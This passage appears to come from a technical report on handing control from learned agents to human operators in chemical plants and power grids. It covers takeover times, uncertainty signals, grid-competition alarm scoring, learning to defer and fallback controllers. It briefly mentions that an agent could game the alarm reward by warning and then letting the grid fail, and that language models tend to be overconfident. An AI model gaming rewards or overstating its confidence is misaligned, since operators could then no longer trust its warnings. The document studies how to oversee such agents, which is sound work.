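Researchers have measured far more takeovers in cars than in control rooms. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 520 average takeover times. They counted the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.87 seconds for drivers who had to brake for an obvious red stop sign to 19.8 seconds for drivers with a 60-second countdown.

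Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues stress the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to. A driver who has a minute to take over has little reason to do it in two seconds, so the time measured doesn't show how fast that driver could be.

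A fast takeover can also be a bad one. The 2019 analysis cites an earlier review of 11 studies, which concluded that longer time budgets lead to better takeovers. The analysis itself examined only time, not quality, according to *Transition from automated to manual driving*, slides by two of its researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020). A newer review, Liang's (2025) *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, nevertheless credits the analysis with showing that longer time budgets lead to slower but better takeovers. Martens and Zhang also warn that averages hide individual drivers who took much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. Times also varied more where the average was longer.

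Drivers' takeover times, measured in seconds, do not predict how long a control room operator needs, which is a matter of minutes. A driver who looks up can see most of the problem through the windscreen, has braked thousands of times, and feels the car respond almost at once. An operator has to infer the problem from instruments that may give conflicting readings, may have to phone someone to carry out the action, and then has to wait for the process to respond. In the formaldehyde simulator, people without the adviser took three to five minutes to make their first control action, even though the faults were fairly simple.

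The two fields also measure different things. A driver has largely completed the takeover when they first touch the brake, but an operator can switch a column to manual within two seconds and still not know why it is flooding. If a plant timed takeovers by when the operator switched to manual, its times would look as good as a driver's but would leave out most of the operator's work.

Some of the patterns may still carry over. A request with a sound probably works better than a silent one, and operators who have practised a takeover probably respond faster. Engineers should plan for slow crews as well as average ones. If crews take eight minutes on average, an eight-minute allowance will be too short for roughly half of them.

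### Cooperation that changes as real time approaches

Operators can avoid much of the time pressure by doing the slow steps earlier, but they then have to plan for a situation that may not occur. Koster and colleagues studied this at TenneT, where operators thought aloud during two sessions in the control room. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but operators have less time to use them. The researchers conclude that a tool such as GridOptions should work differently at each stage.

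Weather forecasts made a day ahead may differ on which lines will be overloaded. In one design, the operator picks the two forecasts that differ most and asks the tool for remedies for each. She then has it test each remedy against the other forecast to look for a plan that works in both, without having to commit to one yet.

Later, when the overload is hours away and the forecast is clearer, the operator and the tool build a plan in stages, with further actions ready in case the overload grows. The tool recalculates as forecasts change and alerts her if the plan is no longer effective.

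After an unexpected outage, there is no time for this. The operator first looks at plans the tool has already calculated, then tells it which region to search and sets a five-minute limit. The tool returns a few options, and she chooses one. Narrowing the search makes it faster, but also makes her responsible for picking the right region.

Koster and colleagues have designed this cooperation but have not reported testing it with operators, so nobody knows how long each step would take under stress. They also assume that the problem is clear in real time. The wrong status for a line misled MISO in 2003, and a fast search based on such an error would produce a useless plan.

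### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls this the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years in its report *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Its investigators found no single cause, but excessive voltage was central. When voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each disconnection can push voltage up further and trip more generators.

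The first significant voltage variations before the blackout came at 10:30, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the grid oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage.

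Operators could lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Staff in Spain switched these by hand and had disconnected some when voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
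| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The collapse took 24 seconds from the first of these losses to the last, with only five seconds between the second and the last. In the example of the overloaded line, the operator needed a minute just to notice the warning. If an agent had been running the grid and had asked for a takeover at 12:32:57, even a skilled and calm operator would have had too little time to respond.

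Even the automatic defences failed, because engineers had designed them to cut off customers when a grid has too little generation. Cutting demand also reduces the load on the lines, so it can't correct excessive voltage and may make it worse.

What people could have done in the ten minutes before the collapse is less clear. Power Magazine reports that the operators did not have enough time for the decisions and processing needed to reconnect the reactors. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that reactors were in any case no substitute for generators that adjust to voltage continuously, which the rules required some generators to do. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but ENTSO-E also found that voltage control by conventional generators was ineffective and that many renewable plants did not respond to voltage at all.

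*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, describes the operators' task as having measures ready beforehand to predict and manage such conditions. According to Enlit, ENTSO-E recommends larger margins for rapid voltage rises, suitable alarm settings and a detailed study of automatic switching for equipment such as reactors. Automatic switching would remove the wait for a human decision, but a reactor that connects when voltage is already low could lower it further.

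### What a person can rescue

An operator can take over successfully if the time available, minus the process's own delay, is longer than a slow crew needs. The benzene column probably meets this condition. Its operator has 23 minutes between the alarm and the flood, so even if the column takes ten minutes to respond, she has 13 minutes to find the extra benzene and cut the steam and feed. The overloaded line also meets the condition if its operator can relieve it by switching.

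If the remedy is slow, a person may only be able to prepare. The operator who has to wait ten minutes for power stations to respond needs a plan before the line fails. Better still, she can move production in advance so that the failure causes no overload. The same applied in Spain before 12:32, when people could still change the conditions in which a fault would occur. A learned agent can help by warning early, while its forecast is still uncertain.

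When there are just seconds left to act, only automatic protection can help, as Bainbridge argued, and it has to suit the fault. An agent that reaches its limits at this point should not rely on an operator to take over. Engineers have to decide beforehand which automatic system will act, and test it against both rising voltage and power shortages.

Many emergencies move from one of these situations to another within minutes. When the reactor cooler is blocked, the operator has hours to look for the fault, then minutes to respond to the alarm before the safety system acts without her. To find out which faults its operators can handle, a plant can time several crews in a simulator, from the warning until the process is safe, and compare the slowest times with the time available.

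## How an agent can signal that it is unsure

An operator's time to take over starts with the warning, and software that monitors a learned agent could give that warning well before the ordinary alarms. Engineers have to choose what the software measures, how often it may alert the operator and what it displays when it does.

### Random, unfamiliar or about to fail

People call an agent unsure for three different reasons. The outcome may be random, so more training data would not help. For example, nobody can know which power line lightning will hit tonight. The situation, such as a feed with 75% benzene, may be unlike the training data, in which case more training would help. Or the agent may be about to fail, meaning the process will leave its safe limits if the agent stays in control.

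An operator deciding whether to take over mainly needs to know whether the agent is likely to fail, and randomness and novelty are unreliable guides to that. The agent could probably run the column at 61% benzene, although its training never included such a feed. It can also fail in a familiar situation. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected about 40,000 failures of three agents on a simulated grid and found that 4,057 followed the loss of one particular line. Once that line was lost, the neighbouring lines overloaded and failed within 15 minutes whatever the agent did, and the outcome was neither random nor new.

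The operator should also respond differently in each case. She can allow for randomness by keeping a margin, for example by running the column further from flooding. In unfamiliar conditions, she can watch the agent more closely or restrict its range. If the agent is about to fail, she has to act. She can't tell which of these to do from a figure such as "confidence 60%" on a screen.

### Ensembles, novelty detectors and conformal prediction

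An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points, or on different parts of the data. Where the data were plentiful, the networks give similar answers. Where there were none, each extrapolates differently, so the spread of their answers measures unfamiliarity. For M networks with predictions yₘ and mean ȳ, the spread is

σ = √( (1/M) · Σ (yₘ − ȳ)² )

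Suppose five networks predict the column's pressure drop ten minutes ahead. With 50% benzene in the feed, they might predict 41, 42, 42, 42 and 43 millibars, a standard deviation of 0.6. With 75%, they might predict 43, 46, 49, 55 and 62, a standard deviation of 6.8. Software could call the operator whenever the standard deviation exceeded 3 millibars.

Disagreement between the networks fails as a sign of uncertainty when they all share a mistake. If engineers trained all five in a simulator whose trays never flood, the networks will predict the same modest rise in pressure drop at 75% benzene, and the agent will seem sure of a wrong prediction.

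A novelty detector ignores the agent's predictions and measures how far the present readings lie from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the list of readings, μ is their average in training, and the matrix Σ records how much each reading varied and which ones moved together. For a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training feeds were spread evenly between 40% and 60% benzene, the standard deviation was 5.8 percentage points, so D is 4.3 for a feed of 75%. With several readings, the detector can also catch unusual combinations of familiar values. High steam flow and a slightly cool lower tray were each common in training, for example, but may rarely have occurred together.

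A detector can miss a change in something it doesn't measure. On a column without a feed analyser, it would have to detect extra benzene in the feed from its effects. A detector also reacts to unfamiliar but harmless conditions. A summer hotter than any in the training data could keep the warning lit for weeks, and operators would stop reading it. Engineers can silence the warning by adding recent data to the reference set, but the detector may then treat a slow fault, such as a cooler filling with deposits, as normal.

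Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction and attaches a hit rate to the range. Engineers take n past cases that they did not use for training, list the size of the prediction error in each, and sort the list. For a hit rate of 1 − α, they pick the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up to a whole number. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest error. If that is 3 millibars, a prediction of 42 becomes a range from 39 to 45. The method works with any model. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, cite research in which conformal prediction measurably improved people's decisions, and another study in which robots used it to decide when to ask a person for help.

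The 90% holds only if new cases come from the same conditions as the old ones. At 75% benzene the error might be 13 millibars, but the software would still add and subtract 3 and display "90%". The 90% is also an average, so the hit rate in the few unfamiliar cases can be much lower. Engineers can update the list of errors as results come in, which widens the range after a change, but only once the first predictions have missed. A novelty detector could remove the "90%" from the screen as soon as the readings fall outside those in the old cases.

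None of these methods directly predicts that the agent will fail. A grid competition tested that harder task.

### The 2021 grid competition

RTE runs a series of competitions called "Learning to run a power network", in which teams submit agents that keep a simulated grid working. For the 2021 edition, the organisers asked teams for agents that would also warn an operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The competition attracted 100 participants.

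*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a grid with 36 substations. Each agent had to run the grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations or changing the output of power stations. About once a day, an automatic opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. The agent failed that week if any customers lost power.

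An agent could send an alarm at any step and name one of three areas of the grid. The organisers limited alarms with an attention budget, a number α that stands for how much attention the operator has left:

α(t + 1) = α(t) − 1 after an alarm

α(t + 1) = α(t) + 1.5/288 otherwise, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 alarms a day, or one every 16 hours. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in a row and then has to wait 16 hours for the next. If it starts a week with a full budget, it can send at most 13 alarms that week.

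An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers reasoned that an operator could not study the problem in less than 10 minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough.

| What happened in the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The agent kept the grid running | 100 |
| The agent failed after a valid alarm | Up to 100, depending on timing and area |
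| The agent failed without a valid alarm | −200 |

For a valid alarm sent m minutes before the failure, Marot and colleagues print this formula:

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − m| / 25) · F

F is 1 if the alarm identified the right area and 0.67 if it did not. For example, an alarm raised 20 minutes ahead for the wrong area is 15 minutes off the ideal, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.67 = 26.8.

The published results, however, list 42.7 for an alarm with this timing. That figure fits a formula with a squared timing term and a factor of exactly two thirds: 100 × (1 − 0.6²) × 2/3 = 42.7. All nine valid alarms in the results fit the squared version. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* also squares the term, but it halves the score for a wrong area. Readers who want to reproduce the results should use the squared form, which takes fewer points off alarms that are a few minutes off.

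The total score for a week was

0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

An agent that failed without a valid alarm scored 90 points less than one that survived, in addition to any loss in the operating score. False alarms used up the alarm budget but did not lower the score, because an agent that survived got its 100 points however often it had raised an alarm. An agent in difficulty could exploit the rules by sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail 35 minutes later to collect the points. Marot and colleagues looked for this among the best agents' failures and found no sign of it.

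### How well the best agents warned

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of its 8.

In six of the other seven failures, the agent sent an alarm only ten minutes before the end and scored nothing for it. Marot and colleagues report that these late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. Alarms this late would have been of little use to an operator whose remedy depends on power stations that need ten minutes to respond. In the seventh failure, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the end and then ran out of budget.

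The agents were worse at identifying where the problem was. Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full credit for its area, fewer than expected from random guessing among three areas. The score may exaggerate this weakness, because RTE's code gives no credit for the area when an alarm names more than one.

The winner sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload. It used a neural network to estimate how each action would change the loads on the lines. The runner-up responded more directly to overloads and disconnected lines, helped by a model trained to recognize when alarms were appropriate. It had too little budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

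Marot and colleagues also tested alarm rules on two simpler agents. Under the basic rule, an agent sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. Under an improved rule, it also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if any of these losses would overload the grid. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios, so an alarm was needed in every one.

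| Agent | Valid alarms with the basic rule | With the improved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for remedies by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The rules worked better for the passive agent because an overload that nobody corrects usually ends in failure. A skilled agent corrects many overloads, so the same rule uses up its limited warnings on problems the agent goes on to solve. The skilled agent's remaining failures also tend to have more complicated causes. Old warning rules may therefore work less well after a company upgrades its agent.

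This was an early result on a small simulated grid, and no operator took part. Marot and colleagues chose the budget of 1.5 alarms a day to model operator attention, but did not measure how many alarms an operator can handle. A strict budget would also be dangerous in a real control room, since an agent that used up its alarms on a bad afternoon could not send any that evening. The budget suits training and scoring better than live operation, where an urgent warning should always reach the operator.

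### The 2023 alerts

Predicting a failure 35 minutes ahead is partly a matter of luck if a random attack causes it. In the 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, agents had a fairer task. They raised alerts for particular lines to indicate that they might not cope if that line failed. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* judges an alert only when the opponent attacks the line, and then checks whether the grid survives the next hour:

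| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the attack | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

Let p be the chance of a blackout if the line fails. The expected reward for an alert is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. For silence it is −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. Alerting pays when

3p − 1 > 1 − 11p

which gives 14p > 2, or p > 1/7. The agent should alert when it puts the risk of a blackout above about 14%.

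In the table, a needless alert scores 2 points lower than justified silence, and a missed blackout scores 12 points lower than a justified alert, so the threshold is 2 / (2 + 12). If a plant considered a miss a hundred times as bad as a false alert, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Because these numbers determine how often operators hear from the agent, engineers should ask the operators before choosing them.

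This reward does not penalize an alert for a line that nobody attacks, so an agent might leave alerts on all over the grid. A sample agent that RTE (2023) published avoids this by simulating the loss of each line one step ahead, ranking the results, and raising alerts for at most the worst 30% of the lines on its list. This method resembles the routine failure tests in grid control rooms, but simulating a single step will miss problems that take half an hour to develop.

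The organisers ranked agents with a separate alert score, which may use different values. In the code for the overall ranking, RTE (2023) gives operation a weight of 0.6, alerts 0.25 and the use of renewable energy 0.15. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from the winning company, Artelys, reports an alert score of 61.13, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two teams. This lead decided the result, since the second team was slightly better at operation and clearly better on renewables. Artelys does not say how many blackouts its agent predicted or how many of its alerts were false, and an operator would need both figures.

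### Why most warnings of rare failures are false

Lehna and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict failures from the state of the grid. It sorted each moment into one of four classes: failure in 25, 15 or 5 minutes, or survival. The best model chose the right class 82% of the time and told failure from survival 87% of the time. Its predictions were confident when failure was five minutes away. When failure was 25 minutes away and a warning would be most useful, it still gave survival an average probability of 38%. More than half of the 30 most important inputs measured how long a line had been overloaded, so the model relied heavily on overloads that an operator could already see.

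Half of the moments in the test came before a failure, by design, whereas almost none do on a real grid. The table applies the same accuracy to 10,000 readings in two settings, assuming the model catches 87% of failures and wrongly flags 13% of safe moments.

| | Half of the readings precede a failure | One in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 4,350 | 9 |
| False warnings | 650 | 1,299 |
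| Share of warnings that are correct | 87% | 0.7% |

With a reading every five minutes, the second setting produces about 37 false warnings a day. In general, if b is the share of readings that precede a failure, s the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of safe readings that it wrongly flags, the share of correct warnings is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, f matters far more than s. Lehna and colleagues chose heavily loaded moments as their examples of survival, so the model would probably raise fewer false warnings on a quiet night. But even if f were only 1%, about 11 in 12 warnings would be false.

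The 2021 winner had a similar problem. It sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day. If that average applies to all of the roughly 132 simulated days it kept the grid running in the tests, it sent about 83 alarms for eight failures.

An agent can be right to send a warning that turns out to be false. Under the 2023 reward, an agent should alert at a risk of 15%, and 85 of every 100 alerts at that level will be false. The reward does not include the effect on the operator, who may look less carefully at the next alert after six false ones. Engineers can reduce this effect by merging repeated warnings about the same problem and by making each warning quick to check.

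Developers are now trying to bring such warnings into control rooms. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, lists an alarm function among the parts of its open-source grid assistant, AINETUS. LF Energy, which hosts the software, promises "uncertainty-aware outputs". According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one aim is to alert the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy. The project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios and, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS, includes protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. None of these accounts gives results on how operators respond to the warnings. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers still had to add a measure of uncertainty to TenneT's GridOptions.

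### Showing operators what the automation is doing

An operator who receives a warning may also want to see what the agent is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether such information helps licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed how automation attached to individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions, was working. Crews performed better with this information. In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Crews did not perform better with these displays, and Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the benefit extends to automation that acts as an agent.

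One possible reason is that a component's state is a single fact, which a designer can show beside the component, such as a valve. Automation that works through a procedure has a history and a plan, which an operator has to leave the process displays to follow. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the third experiment doesn't prove that information about an agent is useless. Military tests of a framework for such displays have not settled the question. Skraaning and colleagues found that the effects on workload were mostly weak, and that trust improved convincingly in some tests but only in parts of others. Designers had also interpreted the framework differently, so the tests did not all examine the same kind of display.

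An agent that runs a distillation column is more like the procedure automation than a single controller, so engineers should test a display of its reasoning with operators before relying on the display. Moghaddam and Alipour report that explanations reduce excessive reliance only when they make checking easy compared with doing the task. A small "75%, trained on 40–60%" label beside the feed reading meets that condition because the operator can compare the numbers at a glance.

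### Language models that sound certain

A language model that advises operators can express doubt in words, but its wording is a poor guide to its accuracy. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, language models in use rarely hedge unless asked, and when asked to state their confidence, they tend to be strongly overconfident. Experiments have linked such confident wording to greater reliance on the models and to more errors by users.

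How often a model guesses also matters. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, looks at the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not mean that a model can answer more questions correctly. The test covers general facts rather than refinery faults, so it gives only a rough idea of how often an adviser would guess in a control room.

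A company can measure the same thing on its own plant. It could ask the adviser several hundred questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each answer, and group the answers by confidence. If the adviser is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be right. The set should include questions that the plant's documents cannot answer, such as the capacity of a pump that does not exist, because an operator dealing with an unusual upset is likely to ask something the documents don't cover. Engineers would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

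Operators will judge the agent's advice by its wording rather than by the agent's test results. A safer design would leave out phrases such as "I am fairly sure" and show a figure from testing, or a live reading that the operator can check against the advice.

### What a useful signal contains

If an agent signals only "low confidence", the operator has to find the problem herself. A more useful signal gives what is wrong, where, how long she has to respond and what the agent has already tried. On the benzene column at 2.12, it might read: "The feed is 75% benzene, and the agent was trained on 40–60%. The lower trays are close to flooding. There are 18 to 28 minutes left to respond. The agent has opened the steam valve from 62% to 70% since 2.10, but the pressure drop is still rising."

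The first part should name the reading that triggered the warning, so the operator can check that reading against the analyser. If the software has detected only that the situation is unfamiliar, it should report this without predicting a failure.

An agent's signal should locate the problem precisely enough for the operator to act. Naming one of three areas of a grid is imprecise, and the best agents in 2021 mostly failed to do even that correctly. In a plant, the signal should name the unit and every valve that the agent is moving there. The operator will then know, for example, that the agent is moving the reflux valve as well as the steam valve, whatever rule decides who controls them next.

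The agent should give the time left as a range, because a single figure looks more certain than it is. The estimate should also allow for the time the operator's remedy takes to work.

A record of what the agent has already tried is the easiest part of the signal to supply and the part designers are most likely to leave out. The 2021 winner tested sequences of actions before every alarm, so it already had a list of remedies that did not work. An operator with that list could avoid spending five minutes on the same search. The signal should separate actions the agent carried out from those it only simulated, because a faulty simulator can make a good remedy look ineffective. For the column operator, this record may be the most useful part of the signal, because it shows that the agent has been adding the steam that is about to flood the trays.

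## How authority should pass between agent and operator

An agent's warning is of little use unless the company has decided beforehand who controls the plant next and what happens if nobody responds.

### Who may start a handover

A handover can start with the operator, the agent or an independent monitor, which is separate software or hardware that watches both the process and the agent. To start one, the operator has to know that she may act without asking permission, which valves the agent controls, and what will control them once it stops. An agent that requests a takeover needs information about the limits of its training and whether anyone is free to respond. Its estimate of those limits is the weak point, because a policy can be wrong without its calculations showing any sign of error. A monitor with its own sensors and its own model of the process avoids this problem, but engineers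 have to set the limits that trigger a handover so that whoever takes over still has time to act.

The operator, the monitor and the agent should have different powers. The operator should be able to take control of any valve at any time without giving a reason. The monitor should be able to remove the agent from control, since a needless removal usually wastes only some energy if something else can run the process. The agent should be able to request a takeover but not to give up control on its own. If it did so while the operator was busy with another unit, nobody would control the column. It should stay in control within tighter limits until the operator or another controller has taken over.

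### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have turned the question of when to hand over into a decision rule. In learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a model from samples of the expert's past decisions. Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, m the expert's answer and y the correct one, and let r(x) be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it does not. Training aims to minimise the expected number of errors that the pair makes:

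L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If interrupting the expert has a downside, engineers can add a threshold. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a version known as Chow's rule, under which the model defers only if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

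Suppose the benzene agent is right 99.5% of the time on familiar feed and 40% on unfamiliar feed, while a fresh operator is right 91% of the time on both. The agent should then keep the familiar cases and hand over the unfamiliar ones. But if an alarm flood has cut the operator's chance of being right to 35%, the agent should keep the unfamiliar cases too, though it will get most of them wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers cases with several experts, where the best rule picks whichever is most likely to be right. The experts don't have to be human, so engineers could include a simple controller among them. If it would steady the column in 80% of unfamiliar cases during an alarm flood, it should take over first.

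The hard part is estimating the operator's current reliability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method estimates an expert's current reliability from whether her recent answers were right. It beat ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in these tests were simulated. The same record would be hard to collect in a control room, because the software can score the operator only on cases it has handed to her, and an operator may see one real upset every two and a half years.

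*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the human's reliability from workload. In its simulation, the human's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case the software hands over. Cases that the software keeps add nothing to the human's load. That assumption suits a radiologist with a pile of scans, but an operator who watches an agent for hours may lose track of the process without handling a single case. The method also sets both a minimum and a maximum number of cases that go to the human. In the paper, these limits serve to reach a target division of labour, but a plant could use the minimum to keep its operators in practice.

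All of these rules also treat a handover as instantaneous. But a column keeps filling with liquid while the operator thinks, unlike an X-ray, which stays the same while the radiologist thinks about it.

### When the operator does not answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked out what software should do while it waits for a person. They had built each member of their research group an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. An early version learned when to ask its user for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One assistant then chose badly when the limit forced a decision, and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another,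 following a learned rule, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The researchers concluded that a single, rigid transfer is the wrong design, and replaced it with a planned sequence of moves. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. The letter D stands for an action that buys time at a cost, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The sequence H D H A means that the agent asks, buys time, asks again and only then acts. For a sequence in which the human has until time T and the agent then decides, the expected utility is

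EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and F(T) is the chance of an answer by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the loss from having waited.

On the benzene column, the agent could give the operator more time with a feed cut that engineers have set in advance. Suppose her answer time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes, and that an answer within 13 minutes prevents flooding. A good decision from her is worth 100 and a flooded column is worth 0. The cut loses production worth 5 and gives her ten more minutes. The table compares an agent whose own decision is worth 40 with one whose decision, such as adding more steam, does harm and is worth −50.

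| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 40 | Agent's decision worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 40 | −50 |
| Ask and keep waiting | 73 | 73 |
| Ask, then the agent decides | 84 | 59 |
| Ask, cut the feed, ask again, then the agent decides | 93 | 84 |
| Ask, cut the feed, ask again and keep waiting | 89 | 89 |

Asking the operator brings the largest improvement, and gaining more time then adds another 9 to 25 points. A time limit that returns the decision to the agent helps only if the agent is still competent, which it may not be in a forced handover. If the agent's decision would do harm, the decision should pass to a simple controller instead when the limit expires. The figures are invented, but a plant could replace them with measured response times.

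Scerri and colleagues report that Friday's successor, which planned its sequences this way, ran day and night for months and made thousands of such decisions sensibly. Users also asked for a way to forbid particular actions, which the researchers added. Delay does little harm in scheduling meetings, since a postponed meeting does not get worse while people wait. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend the same strategies for today's software agents, but add that the agent's model has to include whether an action is reversible and whether a person is available. They also warn that passing a problem to a person achieves nothing if she lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

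### Switching without a jump

Suppose the agent holds a steam valve at 55% open. The manual station, the part of the control system where the operator sets the valve by hand, is still set to 40% from its last use. If she switches to manual, the valve drops by 15 points. If each point passes 0.2 tonnes of steam an hour, the steam flow to the column immediately falls by 3 tonnes an hour.

Tracking prevents this by making the manual station copy the signal going to the valve, typically every second or so, while the agent is in control. The station therefore reads 55% when the operator takes over, and the valve stays where it is until she moves it. The station should also show the measured valve position if there is one, because she couldn't tell from the copied signal alone that the valve had stuck at 48%.

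A conventional temperature loop needs a further step because its output has more than one part. Suppose the first part adds 2 points of valve opening for each degree that the column is too cold, and the second is an integral term that accumulates past errors. If the column is 3 degrees too cold, the first part contributes 6 points. For the loop to start at 55%, the software has to set the integral term to 55 − 6 = 49.

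Without this step, the loop's integral term can keep growing while it has no effect on the process, a problem called integral windup. Suppose the loop runs in the background for 20 minutes while the agent holds the valve and the column stays 3 degrees too cold. If the integral term grows by 0.5 points per degree per minute, it gains 0.5 × 3 × 20 = 30 points. When the loop takes over, it opens the valve from 55% to 85% at once.

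Windup can also happen while the loop is in control. A valve can't open beyond 100%, but without protection the integral term can climb to 160. If the column then becomes 2 degrees too warm, the proportional part subtracts 4 points and the integral term falls by only 1 point a minute. The valve stays fully open for 56 minutes, although the column needs less steam. Engineers prevent this by stopping the integral term from accumulating when the valve reaches its limit.

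### A smooth switch into a drifting process

Bumpless transfer keeps the valve where it was, whether or not that position is safe. If the operator takes over the benzene column's steam at 2.22, tracking leaves the valve where the agent had it. A control engineer who looked only at the valve signal would call the transfer perfect, but the column floods 13 minutes later.

If the agent is still moving a valve when the operator takes over, freezing the valve prevents the agent from completing its correction. This is good if the correction was wrong, but bad if it was holding back a fault. The display should therefore show each valve's position, the direction it was moving, and the trend of the process.

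In some cases the plant should deliberately leave its old position. After a smooth switch, for example, the software could lower the steam from 70% to a preset 50% over five minutes unless the operator stops it. Engineers would have to choose the target for each kind of upset, because less steam protects a column from flooding but may ruin the separation.

### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is simpler than the agent, so engineers can predict its behaviour and test it thoroughly. It has to take over while it can still recover the process. If it needs eight minutes to steady the benzene column and the column will flood at 2.35, it has to start by 2.27.

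*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tested a fallback on simulated local power networks. A learned agent set generators, batteries and voltage equipment. At each step, an ensemble estimated how unfamiliar the situation was. If the estimate passed a threshold, an optimisation program took over and calculated the cheapest settings within the network's limits. Zhang set the threshold using past situations in which the agent had done much worse than a reference controller.

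| Share of serious cases the threshold may miss | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess limit violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

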